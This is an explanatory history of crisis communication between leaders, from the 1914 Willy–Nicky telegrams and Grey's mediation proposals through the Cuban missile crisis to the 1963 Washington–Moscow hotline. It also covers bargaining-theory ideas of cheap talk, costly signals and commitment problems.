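# Crisis communication between leaders, from the 1914 Willy–Nicky telegrams to the 1967 hotline

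## How leaders could reach each other in 1914 and in 1967

Crisis communication between leaders is the exchange of messages between heads of state or government during a confrontation that could end in war. For most of modern history, leaders sent such messages through ambassadors and foreign ministries. A direct channel lets two leaders exchange messages without an ambassador or mediator carrying them. Two uses of direct channels are unusually well documented. In the last days of July 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia telegraphed each other while their armies prepared to fight, and war followed. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the American president Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to each other over a teletype link, the hotline, and their countries stayed out of the war. The two crises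 also differed in their quarrels, armies and weapons, so the outcomes alone prove little about the effect of the channel.

### The July crisis up to 28 July 1914

Two groups of great powers faced each other in Europe in 1914. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and Italy was a less dependable third partner. France and Russia had promised each other military help in a war with Germany. Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia but had not committed itself to fight for either. Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, had no alliance with a great power, though Russia regarded itself as its protector. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb student shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. The Austro-Hungarian government blamed Serbia and wanted to attack it, but this risked war with Russia, so it first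 asked Germany for support.

The Austro-Hungarian ambassador, Szögyény-Marich (1914), described his lunch with the Kaiser on 5 July in a telegram that historians now print as *The “Blank Check”*. The Kaiser first declined to give a definite answer before seeing his chancellor, because he had to reckon with "a serious complication in Europe". When the ambassador pressed him again after the meal, the Kaiser authorised him to report that Austria-Hungary could count on Germany's full support even in that case. He added that Russia was not at all ready for war and that it would be regrettable to let such a favourable moment pass. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit. Serbia accepted most of it but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on Serbian soil. On 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegraph.

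That was still a war between two states. Mobilisation, which means calling up reserves and moving an army to its war positions, could turn it into a European one. The continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform in peacetime. The rest were civilians who had to report to depots, collect rifles and horses, and travel to the frontier on trains that the general staffs had timetabled years before. Germany needed about two weeks for this, and Russia needed a good deal longer because it had greater distances to cover and fewer railways. A state that started first gained days on its neighbour. Germany's position was the most awkward, because its generals planned to defeat France before Russia's army had assembled. Every day of Russian mobilisation left them less time to do so, even if the Tsar intended it only as a threat.

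### How a message travelled in 1914

Statesmen in that last week were therefore counting in days and sometimes in hours, and the ordinary route for a message was slow. A foreign minister drafted an instruction, and clerks turned it into code and then into cipher. Steury (2004), in a review of *Under the Wire*, a history of telegraph diplomacy, counts this work as part of composing any diplomatic message. The telegraph office sent the message, and the embassy at the other end deciphered it. The ambassador then called on the foreign minister there, put the point in his own words, listened to the reply and returned to the embassy to write a report, which clerks enciphered and sent home. Transmission took minutes, but with the clerks' work at both ends a telegram commonly needed something like two to four hours to get from one desk to the other, and a question with its answer could take most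 of a day. Hundreds of telegrams passed between the capitals in the week before the war, by the count in CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014), so messages also had to queue.

Sending the message through an ambassador changed it as well as delaying it. Vienna received the Kaiser's words of 5 July only in a summary by its ambassador, Szögyény-Marich, who decided how much weight to give the Kaiser's first hesitation and how much to give his later promise. A minister who read such a report had to judge both the speaker and the ambassador.

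In 1914, monarchs could telegraph each other directly from palace to palace. Wilhelm and Nicholas, relatives who wrote to each other in English and signed themselves Willy and Nicky, did so without a cipher or an ambassador. An open telegram of this kind could arrive within the hour, but any telegraph clerk along the line could read it, and nothing ensured that each message answered the last. According to the encyclopedia entry *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, their first two were sent at about the same time in the small hours of 29 July, and neither answered the other.

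The historian David Paull Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* that the faster pace of disputes after the telegraph encouraged statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when crises were shorter. Before the telegraph, a government that had received an insulting note might have weeks before its reply could have any effect, but in 1914 it had an afternoon. If Nickles is right, a quicker channel can do harm as well as good, and the people who designed the hotline half a century later had reason to ask how fast it should be.

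### Eleven and a half hours in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to design the hotline. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the U.S. Navy began to stop ships bound for the island. Both sides had far better communication lines than the diplomats of 1914, but they still sent their leaders' letters through embassies.

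On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote privately to President John F. Kennedy to propose a way out. Soviet ships would carry no more arms to Cuba, the United States would promise not to invade, and Soviet military specialists would then no longer be needed on the island. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington), according to the embassy's covering lines in the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Embassy staff translated it into English and headed their telegram 7 p.m. (noon in Washington). Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *A Chronology of Events*, write that the first of the telegram's four sections reached the State Department at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m. According to a note on the copy in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the text went on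 to the White House at 9:15.

The total was eleven hours and thirty-two minutes. If the heading on the telegram shows when the translation was ready, translating took a little over two hours, and the longest stretch was the six hours when an English text existed in Moscow but none of it had reached Washington.

Kennedy had not yet answered when, at 9 the next morning, Radio Moscow began to broadcast a second message with a harder condition, that the Americans also take their missiles out of Turkey. The White House read the full text at 11:03 off the ticker of the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the American agency that monitored foreign radio. Kennedy had received two offers from Khrushchev on different terms within fourteen hours, and his advisers had to work out the order in which Khrushchev had sent his messages. Kennedy chose to answer the first letter. His staff gave the reply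 to the press as well as to the embassy, to avoid delay. Khrushchev also used Radio Moscow to accept on 28 October. Kennedy (1962) began his reply, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, by explaining that he was answering the broadcast at once although the official text had not yet reached him.

Broadcasting messages by radio was faster but made them public. Khrushchev's demand about Turkey was public before Kennedy could consider it, and most of Kennedy's advisers thought an open trade could split NATO. The president's brother Robert secretly gave the Soviet ambassador an oral assurance about the missiles in Turkey. Fidel Castro had no say in the settlement, although the Soviet missiles were in Cuba, and was furious when he heard of it.

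Informal go-betweens caused a different problem, since it could be unclear whom they spoke for. On 26 October 1962 Aleksandr Fomin, the KGB's station chief in Washington, proposed a settlement over lunch with a television reporter. American officials assumed that he spoke for the Kremlin and interpreted Khrushchev's letter that night in light of his proposal. Chang and Kornbluh cite later Soviet evidence that he did not speak for the Kremlin, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* also concludes that he acted on his own initiative.

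Slow letters would not necessarily have caused a war. The two sides settled the crisis without a direct line, and an ambassador conveyed the most delicate part of the bargain in a single evening. But because of the delays, each leader spent most of a day acting on information about the other that was half a day old, while American and Soviet forces were in contact. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without orders from Moscow, and Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin had ordered it.

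### The agreement of 20 June 1963

The idea of a line between Washington and Moscow was older than the Cuban missile crisis. Electrospaces' *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history by a communications researcher, traces one proposal to the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling in 1958. Two years later Jess Gorkin, editor of the magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking both leaders whether a world must be lost "for want of a telephone call". Military and State Department officials reportedly disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge. In 1962 both governments included better communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties, but according to the State Department's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet side would not separate it from the rest of its programme. On 12 December, six weeks after the missile crisis,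 an American working paper suggested agreeing on such measures separately. It proposed reserving the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation.

American and Soviet delegates signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), required each government to maintain the part of the line on its own territory, keep it working continuously, and promptly deliver any message from the other's head of government to its own. It did not require either government to send messages, answer them, or be truthful in them.

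The annex specified a main telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a reserve radio circuit through Tangier in Morocco. The reserve was useful when the cable was damaged. Electrospaces reports that a Danish bulldozer driver once cut it near Copenhagen and that a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. Operators at each end typed messages on teleprinters, which printed them at the other end at up to 66 words a minute. At that rate, a letter of 3,000 words, roughly the length of Khrushchev's, takes three quarters of an hour to send.

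On the hotline, each side wrote in its own language, so the Americans sent Moscow four sets of machines with Latin letters, and the Soviets sent Washington four sets with Cyrillic letters. The recipient translated the messages. Each leader could therefore be sure that the words leaving his capital were his own, and any translation mistake would happen on the side that could ask for a correction.

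Neither government would show the other its secret cipher machines, so they bought a commercial model made in Norway, which cost about a thousand dollars. The machine combined each character of a message with one from a punched "one-time tape", which held a random sequence as long as the message. The transmitted text was then as random as the tape, and the receiving machine recovered the message by subtracting the same sequence, using an identical tape. Operators destroyed each tape after one use, and an eavesdropper without a copy could not read the message, however much computing power he had. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and sent them by courier through the embassies, much as couriers had carried letters in 1914.

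The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. Washington's first test message was the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the ten digits. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the city's setting sun. Operators then tested the line every day. The American terminal, which technicians called MOLINK for "Moscow link", was in the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where two-man teams worked eight-hour shifts under an officer who was also a translator. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the line ended in the White House until 5 June 1967, when Kosygin sent what the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* counts as the first substantive message. According to the times in The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, that message took twelve minutes to reach the Pentagon.

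### Why the hotline carried text

The hotline carried written messages, and the red telephone of films and cartoons never existed. The planners deliberately rejected a voice line, and the usual explanation is that they wanted leaders to have time to think. A person on the telephone has to say something, and Electrospaces points out that a hurried or misheard reply is dangerous in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* adds that leaders without a common language would have depended on interpreters translating at speed, whereas a written message could be read twice and discussed before anyone replied.

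The other reason was technical. A telex line could be tapped, but one-time tape made the intercepted text useless. Voice encryption in the early 1960s was either weak or secret, and governments do not share secret methods with their adversaries. The historian Bernd Greiner puts this loosely in DW's *Ukraine war* when he says that a telex, unlike a telephone, could not be tapped.

Written messages leave a record that helps a leader's staff during a crisis and historians afterwards. Writing does not by itself make messages careful, as the telegrams of July 1914 show. The hotline combined written messages with privacy, a known sender and delivery in minutes. The Kaiser and the Tsar had speed and a known sender but no privacy. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to choose between privacy and speed on any given day.

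### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitment problems

Even if the line works perfectly, the person at the other end may not believe the message. Three ideas from bargaining theory help here, and most of what follows draws on Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and two articles by the political scientist James Fearon, "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) and "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997).

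Fearon starts from the puzzle of why states ever fight, since war destroys things and there should always be some peaceful bargain that both sides prefer. Suppose states A and B quarrel over a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability p, and the costs of fighting are a for A and b for B. A then expects p − a from war, and B expects 1 − p − b. Any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better for both than fighting. If p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, both prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

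One answer is that neither side knows how strong the other is or how much it fears the losses, and both have reason to lie. A wants B to think that it is stronger and less afraid than it is. A message saying so is **cheap talk**, a statement that requires no sacrifice from the sender and that a liar could make just as easily. A used-car seller's claim that the car has never given any trouble is cheap talk, since the owner of a wreck would say the same. Cheap talk can still be useful where nobody gains by lying. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor believe each other about who will step left.

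A **costly signal** is an act or statement that a bluffer would be less willing to make because it costs or risks something. If a used-car seller offers in writing to pay for every repair in the first year, that is evidence that the car is sound, because the owner of a wreck would lose money on the promise. Fearon distinguishes signals that tie the sender's hands from signals that sink a cost at once. The written guarantee ties the seller's hands, since he pays only if the car breaks down, while paying for an independent inspection before the sale is a sunk cost. States use both kinds of signal. A leader who makes a public threat will look weak if he drops it, and one who calls up reservists has already spent the money. Mobilisation is expensive enough to be believed, but it also brings the army closer to attacking, so the other side cannot easily tell whether it is a warning or preparation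 for an attack.

The third idea, the **commitment problem**, does not depend on anyone lying. A deal fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later, even if both want it now. Suppose an employee has an offer from another firm, and her manager promises her a raise next year if she turns it down. He may mean it, but she knows he will have no reason to pay once the other offer is gone, so she leaves. In Schelling's own example, a kidnapper would like to release his victim, and the victim would gladly promise not to identify him, but they may find no way to make that promise binding.

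Fearon's numbers show how this produces war. If A's chance of winning is 0.6 today and 0.9 next year, with costs as before, then next year A could get 0.8 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves B at most 0.2. If B fights today, it expects 0.3, so it does better to attack now unless it can gain enough in the meantime to make up the difference. A can sincerely promise to remain content with 0.6, but B will have no way to enforce the promise next year. Faster or more honest messages would not help, because both sides already know all the numbers. Only something that limits A's future strength or penalizes A for breaking its promise would help.

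A crisis over AI projects would be a confrontation in which one state fears what another's advanced AI system or development programme has done or will soon be able to do. Part of that fear is older than the hotline. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* quotes the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's warning that weapons control systems were becoming "more and more independent of the people who create them". If a rival's system has broken into a state's power grid, the state's government will want to know whether anyone ordered it, and a quick message might tell it, if it has grounds to believe the sender. If the government instead fears that a rival's programme will have an overwhelming lead by next year, it is in B's position.

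## Grey's mediation proposals, 24 July to 1 August 1914

Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, spent the last week of July 1914 trying to mediate. He worked mostly through Germany, because Austria-Hungary depended on German support and would listen to a German request before a British one. Grey gave his proposals to the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, who telegraphed them to Berlin. If the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, or the state secretary for foreign affairs, Gottlieb von Jagow, decided to forward a proposal, he telegraphed the German ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, who then called on the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold. Grey could not see what happened to a proposal after Lichnowsky sent it.

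Historians can trace Grey's proposals through the telegrams because the governments later printed their files. The first publications were selective. The German Foreign Office published *The German White-Book* (1914) in August 1914 to show that Russia had caused the war. After the war the same ministry issued a far larger collection, *Die Deutschen Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch 1914* (Auswärtiges Amt, 1921), and *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914* (Gooch and Temperley, 1926) followed on the British side. Most telegrams in these volumes are marked with times accurate to within about an hour. According to the introduction to the British volume, the hour of receipt seems to be when a clerk began deciphering.

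### Four powers, then a conference

On 24 July the Austro-Hungarian ambassador gave Grey a copy of the ultimatum to Serbia. In conversation with the French ambassador and Lichnowsky, Grey then suggested that Germany, France, Italy and Britain, which had no direct interest in Serbia, should together urge moderation in Vienna and St Petersburg if Austria-Hungary and Russia came close to war. He also asked for a longer deadline for Serbia. Jagow forwarded that request only on the afternoon of 25 July, about two hours before the ultimatum expired, and Austria-Hungary did not extend the deadline.

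Jagow accepted four-power action in principle. According to the White-Book, however, mediation could cover only relations between Austria-Hungary and Russia, not the quarrel with Serbia, which was "a purely Austro-Hungarian affair". Russia's complaint was about what Austria-Hungary meant to do to Serbia, so the four powers could do little except ask Russia to put up with it.

Grey's next proposal, on Sunday 26 July, was more definite. He was at his fishing cottage in Hampshire when Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, suggested a conference to him by telegram. Grey agreed, and at three in the afternoon the Foreign Office telegraphed Paris, Berlin and Rome, asking each government to instruct its ambassador in London to meet Grey at once and look for a way out. Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia were to suspend active military operations in the meantime. The model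 was a conference of ambassadors that Grey had chaired in London during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, but the new plan left out the Austro-Hungarian and Russian ambassadors, who had taken part in the earlier one.

France and Italy accepted Grey's proposal for a conference. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, was willing to stand aside for it if his own talks with Vienna failed. On 27 July Jagow told the British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Edward Goschen, that the conference would amount to a court of arbitration and that nobody could call it unless Austria-Hungary and Russia asked. The White-Book also says that Germany could not call its ally "before a European tribunal", though it claims to approve of the idea of a conference.

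The German government had a second reason, which *A Popular History of The Great War* gives as the main one: Russia and Austria-Hungary meant to negotiate directly. A German study, *Der österreichisch-russische Konflikt*, also treats Sazonov's offer of direct talks on 26 July as the route that Berlin expected to work. That preference was reasonable on 27 July, but the next day Berchtold declined to discuss the ultimatum with Russia. He did not authorise his ambassador in St Petersburg to begin conversations until 29 July, a day after Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia. He did so at German prompting, and mainly to explain the demands.

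Jagow's objection to the conference had some force, since Austria-Hungary would have had only one reliable friend at the table and Italy's vote was uncertain. But he could have answered with a different plan. Lichnowsky, who had urged his government to accept, wrote afterwards in *Prince Lichownowsky's Reply to Sir Edward Grey* that Grey had begged the Germans to make a proposal of their own, and summed up bitterly, "We insisted on war". Lichnowsky was defending his own record, so his judgement of his superiors' motives is weaker evidence than his report of Grey's request.

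### A proposal forwarded without support

By 27 July Grey had read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum and thought it conceded more than anyone could have expected. He asked Lichnowsky to have the German government press Austria-Hungary either to accept the reply or to use it as a basis for talks. Bethmann forwarded this to Vienna shortly before midnight. He told Tschirschky that Germany had already refused one British proposal and could not refuse another out of hand, or the world would hold it responsible for the war. He asked for Berchtold's opinion but made no recommendation. He also left out Lichnowsky's closing remark that people in London believed the key to the situation lay in Berlin.

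Berchtold had reason to take the message lightly. Earlier that evening the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin, Szögyény-Marich, who had also reported the Kaiser's promise of 5 July, sent Vienna an account of a confidential talk with Jagow. In the translation that Mental Floss prints, Jagow warned him that Germany might soon pass on British mediation proposals. He said the German government did not associate itself with them, was "even decidedly against their being considered", and was forwarding them only because Britain had asked, in order to keep Britain from siding with Russia and France.

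The ambassador's report is the strongest evidence that Berlin relayed Grey's proposals dishonestly. Jagow and Bethmann denied the account after the war, and their defenders suggested that the ambassador, who was in his seventies and near the end of his posting, had misunderstood. He may have sharpened the wording, but the substance is close to what Bethmann wrote to Tschirschky the same night, and it is hard to see why an ambassador would invent it.

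Berchtold refused the proposal on 29 July because, according to the White-Book, it "had come too late, the hostilities having already been opened". Berchtold himself had asked Emperor Franz Joseph on 27 July to approve the declaration of war on Serbia, arguing in part that the other powers might otherwise attempt another peaceful settlement.

### Halt in Belgrade

The Kaiser read Serbia's reply on the morning of 28 July, the day after he returned from a cruise off Norway, and decided that it removed every reason for war. The Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade, Baron Giesl, had left as soon as he saw the reply, and the Kaiser noted in a margin that Giesl could have stayed. At ten o'clock he wrote to Jagow with a plan that historians call the Halt in Belgrade. The Austro-Hungarian army should occupy Belgrade, just across the border, as a pledge that Serbia would keep its promises, and stop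 there while others negotiated. The occupation would also give the army some satisfaction after it had mobilised again for nothing. The Kaiser was willing to mediate on that basis.

Three weeks earlier he had told Szögyény-Marich that the moment for war was favourable. Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014) considers whether he had suddenly grasped the risk, feared that Britain would fight, or wanted to look peaceful for the record, and concludes that nobody can settle the question. The last possibility is the least convincing because the letter was an internal instruction.

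Austria-Hungary declared war about an hour after the Kaiser wrote. Even an instant relay would probably not have prevented the declaration, but Berchtold could have learned that day that his main supporter saw no cause for war. Bethmann did not telegraph Tschirschky until 10:15 in the evening, and he left out the Kaiser's offer to mediate and his opinion that the reasons for war had gone. The occupation was now to last until Serbia had met all the Austro-Hungarian demands. Bethmann also told Tschirschky to avoid giving the impression that Germany wished to hold its ally back. He wrote that the aim was to let Austria-Hungary achieve its object without a world war, or, if war came anyway, to have it start under better conditions for Germany. A reader in Vienna would have taken the telegram as advice on how to present Austro-Hungarian policy.

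The plan also had a practical flaw. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, could not invade before about 12 August, and he intended to attack mainly from the west, across the river Drina, rather than at Belgrade. Gunboats shelled the city on the night of 28 July, but for two weeks no Austro-Hungarian army would be there to halt. But diplomats could have used those two weeks to negotiate if the other armies had stayed at home.

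On 29 July Grey, who did not know of the Kaiser's letter, proposed nearly the same idea. He told Lichnowsky that Austria-Hungary might occupy Belgrade or other places and then announce its conditions. He let the Germans choose the method of mediation and said it would start as soon as Germany would "press the button". In the same conversation he gave what he called a private and friendly warning. Britain could stand aside from a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia, but if Germany and France came in, the British government would have to decide quickly and could not wait on the sidelines for long.

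Lichnowsky was not surprised. By his own account, he replied that he had always reported that Germany must expect Britain to oppose it in a war with France. His telegram reached Berlin at 9:12 p.m.

### The night of 29–30 July

Late that evening, Bethmann received Goschen and offered to take no territory from France in Europe if Britain promised to remain neutral. Grey refused the next day. Bethmann apparently read Lichnowsky's report only after Goschen had left, and learned from it that Britain would probably not agree to stay neutral.

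Bethmann then changed his tone with Vienna. At 2:55 a.m. he sent Tschirschky the text of Lichnowsky's report, this time including the warning. He added that if Austria-Hungary refused all mediation, the two allies would face four great powers without help from Italy or Romania, and he urgently recommended accepting mediation on honourable terms. Five minutes later he sent another telegram, saying that Germany would fulfil its duty as an ally but must refuse to let Vienna draw it frivolously into a world war without listening to German advice.

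Tschirschky gave Berchtold the messages on 30 July, and Berchtold went to Emperor Franz Joseph. That afternoon the emperor, Berchtold and Conrad decided to continue the war against Serbia and to order general mobilisation. They also decided to answer Grey politely without accepting the substance of his proposal, and left the wording to a council of ministers on 31 July. The council agreed to consider mediation only if the operations in Serbia continued and Russia stopped its mobilisation.

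Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, also sent Vienna advice, telegraphing Conrad on 30 July that Austria-Hungary should mobilise against Russia at once and that Germany would follow. When Berchtold saw Moltke's and Bethmann's messages together, he asked which of them was in charge in Berlin. Bethmann drafted another appeal for Grey's proposal at nine on the evening of 30 July. He suspended it before midnight after the general staff reported on Russian preparations, ending his serious pressure on Vienna after less than a day.

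The White-Book claims instead that the Germans, "Shoulder to shoulder with England", supported every promising proposal, and that Russia then ordered general mobilisation before Vienna's answer could reach Berlin. According to *On This Day*, a chronology of the war, King George V gave the Tsar much the same account on 1 August, saying that Germany had recommended the British plan but that news of Russia's mobilisation had interrupted the Austro-Hungarian ministers. The White-Book has the order of events right, since Russia did mobilise on the afternoon of 30 July, but Franz Joseph and his advisers decided to refuse that same afternoon, before they knew of the mobilisation.

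Grey made one more attempt on the morning of 31 July. He told Lichnowsky that if Germany put forward any reasonable proposal and Russia and France rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. No one in Berlin took up the offer. The Kaiser and the Tsar had been telegraphing each other directly for two days. That afternoon, the German government decided to send Russia an ultimatum with a twelve-hour limit.

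### The misread message of 1 August

Lichnowsky telegraphed Berlin at 11:14 a.m. on 1 August with what looked like a British offer. Grey's private secretary, Sir William Tyrrell, had told him that Grey hoped to make a helpful statement after that day's Cabinet. Lichnowsky inferred from Tyrrell's hints that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would stay neutral and guarantee French neutrality. Grey had also telephoned to ask whether Germany would leave France alone if France stayed out of a war between Germany and Russia. Lichnowsky said yes on his own authority. A second telegram, sent at 2:10 p.m., reported that Grey would have proposals about British neutrality even if Germany fought both France and Russia. Lichnowsky was to see Grey at 3:30 p.m.

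The first telegram took about four hours to arrive, allowing for the time difference, and reached the Kaiser just after he had signed the order for general mobilisation at five. The German war plan set aside its first six weeks for fighting France (Sass, 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). The Kaiser saw no need for the western half of the plan if France was going to stay out. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he ordered Moltke to "march the whole of the army to the East". Moltke answered that nobody could redeploy a million men at short notice, and that the French might attack from behind. The Kaiser let the mobilisation go ahead as planned but forbade the army to enter Luxembourg, its first step westward. A small detachment had already seized a railway station there, and officers went after it to call it back.

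At about seven the Kaiser telegraphed George V. He accepted what he took to be an offer of French neutrality, provided that the British army and navy guaranteed it, and said that he was stopping his troops at the frontier. The king sent for Grey, who drafted a reply saying that there must be "some misunderstanding" about a suggestion made in a friendly conversation between Grey and Lichnowsky. They had been discussing how to keep the French and German armies from fighting while Austria-Hungary and Russia might still reach an agreement. The reply reached Berlin at about eleven. The Kaiser called Moltke back and told him he could now do what he wanted, and the troops entered Luxembourg.

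By then Lichnowsky had known for hours that there was no offer. Wilson (1994), in *Understanding the ‘misunderstanding’ of 1 August 1914*, cites the diary of R. D. Blumenfeld, editor of the *Daily Express*, who met Lichnowsky in St James's Park as he came out of his half-past-three interview with Grey. Lichnowsky told him, before the Kaiser gave his order to Moltke, that Britain was likely to side with the French. Grey had concentrated on Belgium in the interview. In his telegram to Goschen, which *A Popular History* reprints, Grey called the German reply about Belgian neutrality "a matter of very great regret" because of its effect on British feeling. Lichnowsky asked whether a German promise to respect Belgium would secure British neutrality, and Grey would not commit himself.

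Historians disagree about whether Lichnowsky misheard, but he reported Tyrrell's hints too confidently and before he had spoken to Grey in person. Grey's suggestions were serious, however. The same afternoon he telegraphed the British ambassador in Paris, Sir Francis Bertie, that the French and German armies might perhaps mobilise and then both stay on their own side of the border. Bertie replied the next day that France could hardly do so while Germany attacked its ally Russia. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), takes such evidence to mean that Grey did suggest a way of keeping the west out of the war. On that reading, the king's reference to a "misunderstanding" in his telegram was partly a tactful retreat. The Cabinet had never decided to offer neutrality, but the Kaiser acted as though it had.

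The Kaiser's error began with messages passed through a private secretary and an ambassador, and his direct exchange with the king corrected it in about four hours. The correction did not help peace, because the Kaiser had been holding the German army back from Luxembourg on the basis of the false report and now let it advance.

### Why the proposals failed

Dishonesty in Berlin explains much of what happened from 25 to 28 July. Jagow held up the request for more time and told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador to disregard British proposals, and Bethmann took twelve hours to pass on a weaker version of the Kaiser's plan. Konrad Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (2012, first published in 1969) describes Bethmann's policy as a calculated risk in which he wanted a local war, would accept a continental one and hoped to avoid a world war. A chancellor with these aims would obstruct mediation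 while he thought Britain would stay out and support it once he thought otherwise, which is roughly what Bethmann did. But dishonesty cannot explain what happened on 30 July, when he forwarded Grey's proposal with its warning intact, pressed hard for it and was still refused.

Austria-Hungary's refusal best explains why mediation failed throughout the week. Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) argues that after the Kaiser's promise of 5 July, a diplomatic solution was the option Vienna liked least. Berchtold declared war partly to forestall mediation, and he and the emperor turned it down again when Germany, their only strong ally, asked them to accept. They could refuse because Germany never plainly threatened to withdraw its support, which would have tested their resolve. Bethmann's sharpest telegram repeated that Germany would fulfil its obligations, and Moltke was promising to mobilise.

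Critics fault Grey for warning Germany too late and too softly. Bethmann's change of tone within hours of reading the warning suggests that an earlier one might have had more effect. Helfferich's *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, a German polemic against the Allies, quotes a 27 July report from the French embassy in London. According to the report, Nicolson had said that Lichnowsky could no longer doubt Britain's freedom to intervene. The French diplomat thought war could be prevented only if Germany was certain that Britain would side with France.

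Grey could not honestly have given that certainty. Spartacus Educational's *Edward Grey* quotes his memoirs, in which he wrote that he thought Britain must support France but doubted that the Cabinet, Parliament or country would agree, and that he expected to resign if they did not. The introduction to Gooch and Temperley's volume attributes his silence to the "very serious division of opinion" in the Cabinet. A firm promise might also have encouraged Russia and France to take more risks. His private warning was a weak signal because he could drop it without anyone knowing. The navy's announcement on 27 July that it was keeping the fleet together after exercises was a better signal because it was public, but it did not commit Britain to a land war.

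Time was short, and officials at either end of the telegraph caused more of the delay than the telegraph itself. Lichnowsky's report of 29 July reached Berlin in under three hours, but the Kaiser's letter of 28 July was in the city for twelve hours before officials sent anything to Vienna. The deadline came from Russia's mobilisation and the German war plan, since the Austro-Hungarian army needed two more weeks before it could attack Serbia. A faster relay would have given Berchtold about a day longer to consider a proposal he did not want.

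Historians disagree mostly about how much of this was deliberate. Annika Mombauer, who edited a large collection of documents on the crisis (2013), holds that leaders in Vienna and Berlin knowingly risked a European war and that Grey could have done little to stop them. Clark spreads the responsibility more widely. He thinks that Grey's proposals took little account of Austria-Hungary's need for security against Serbia, and that Grey did too little to restrain Russia. Otte is more favourable to Grey and mainly blames Vienna's determination and Berlin's recklessness, though he also sees failures of judgement in every capital. The disagreement about Grey matters less for 30 July, when Bethmann delivered Grey's proposal promptly and in full and the emperor's advisers still chose to continue the war.

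## The Willy–Nicky telegrams, 29 July to 1 August 1914

Kaiser Wilhelm and Tsar Nicholas exchanged ten telegrams between the early hours of 29 July and the night of 1 August, while Grey's last proposals were going to Vienna through Berlin. Grey could only ask other governments to hold back their armies, but each emperor commanded his own and could start or stop its mobilisation with a signature. They wrote in English, although French was still the usual language of diplomacy. Žukas (2026), in *Cousins on the Brink*, attributes this to family ties, as Wilhelm was a grandson of Queen Victoria and Nicholas had married one of her granddaughters.

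The German Foreign Office printed nine of the ten telegrams in its White-Book in August 1914, within days of the last one. The ministry's post-war collection adds the drafts, the dispatch times and the Kaiser's margin notes. The Spectator's *The Guilt of William Hohenzollern* (1920) credits the collection to Karl Kautsky, a veteran socialist, and defends his honesty by noting that moderate socialists and Bolsheviks disliked him equally. Kautsky blamed the Kaiser heavily, but the drafts and dispatch times do not depend on his opinions.

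The table gives local times at the sender's end. Clocks in St Petersburg ran about an hour ahead of those in Berlin.

| No. | Sender | Sent | Hour printed in August 1914 | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tsar | 29 July, 1:00 a.m. | 29 July, 1 p.m. | Calls the war on Serbia ignoble and asks the Kaiser to restrain his ally |
| 2 | Kaiser | 29 July, 1:45 a.m. | 28 July, 10:45 p.m. | Wants the murderers punished and promises to urge Austria-Hungary towards an understanding with Russia |
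| 3 | Kaiser | 29 July, 6:30 p.m. | 29 July, 6:30 p.m. | Suggests that Russia remain a spectator and warns that military measures would endanger his mediation |
| 4 | Tsar | 29 July, 8:20 p.m. | Omitted | Asks why the German ambassador's tone was so different and proposes the Hague |
| 5 | Tsar | 30 July, 1:20 a.m. | 30 July, 1:20 p.m. | Mentions military measures decided five days earlier and asks for strong pressure on Austria-Hungary |
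| 6 | Kaiser | 30 July, 3:30 p.m. | 30 July, 1 a.m. | Makes the Tsar solely responsible for peace or war |
| 7 | Kaiser | 31 July, about 2 p.m. | 31 July, 2 p.m. | Offers peace if Russia stops its military measures |
| 8 | Tsar | 31 July, about 2 p.m. | 31 July, 2 p.m. | Cannot stop the measures but gives his solemn word that his troops will not provoke |
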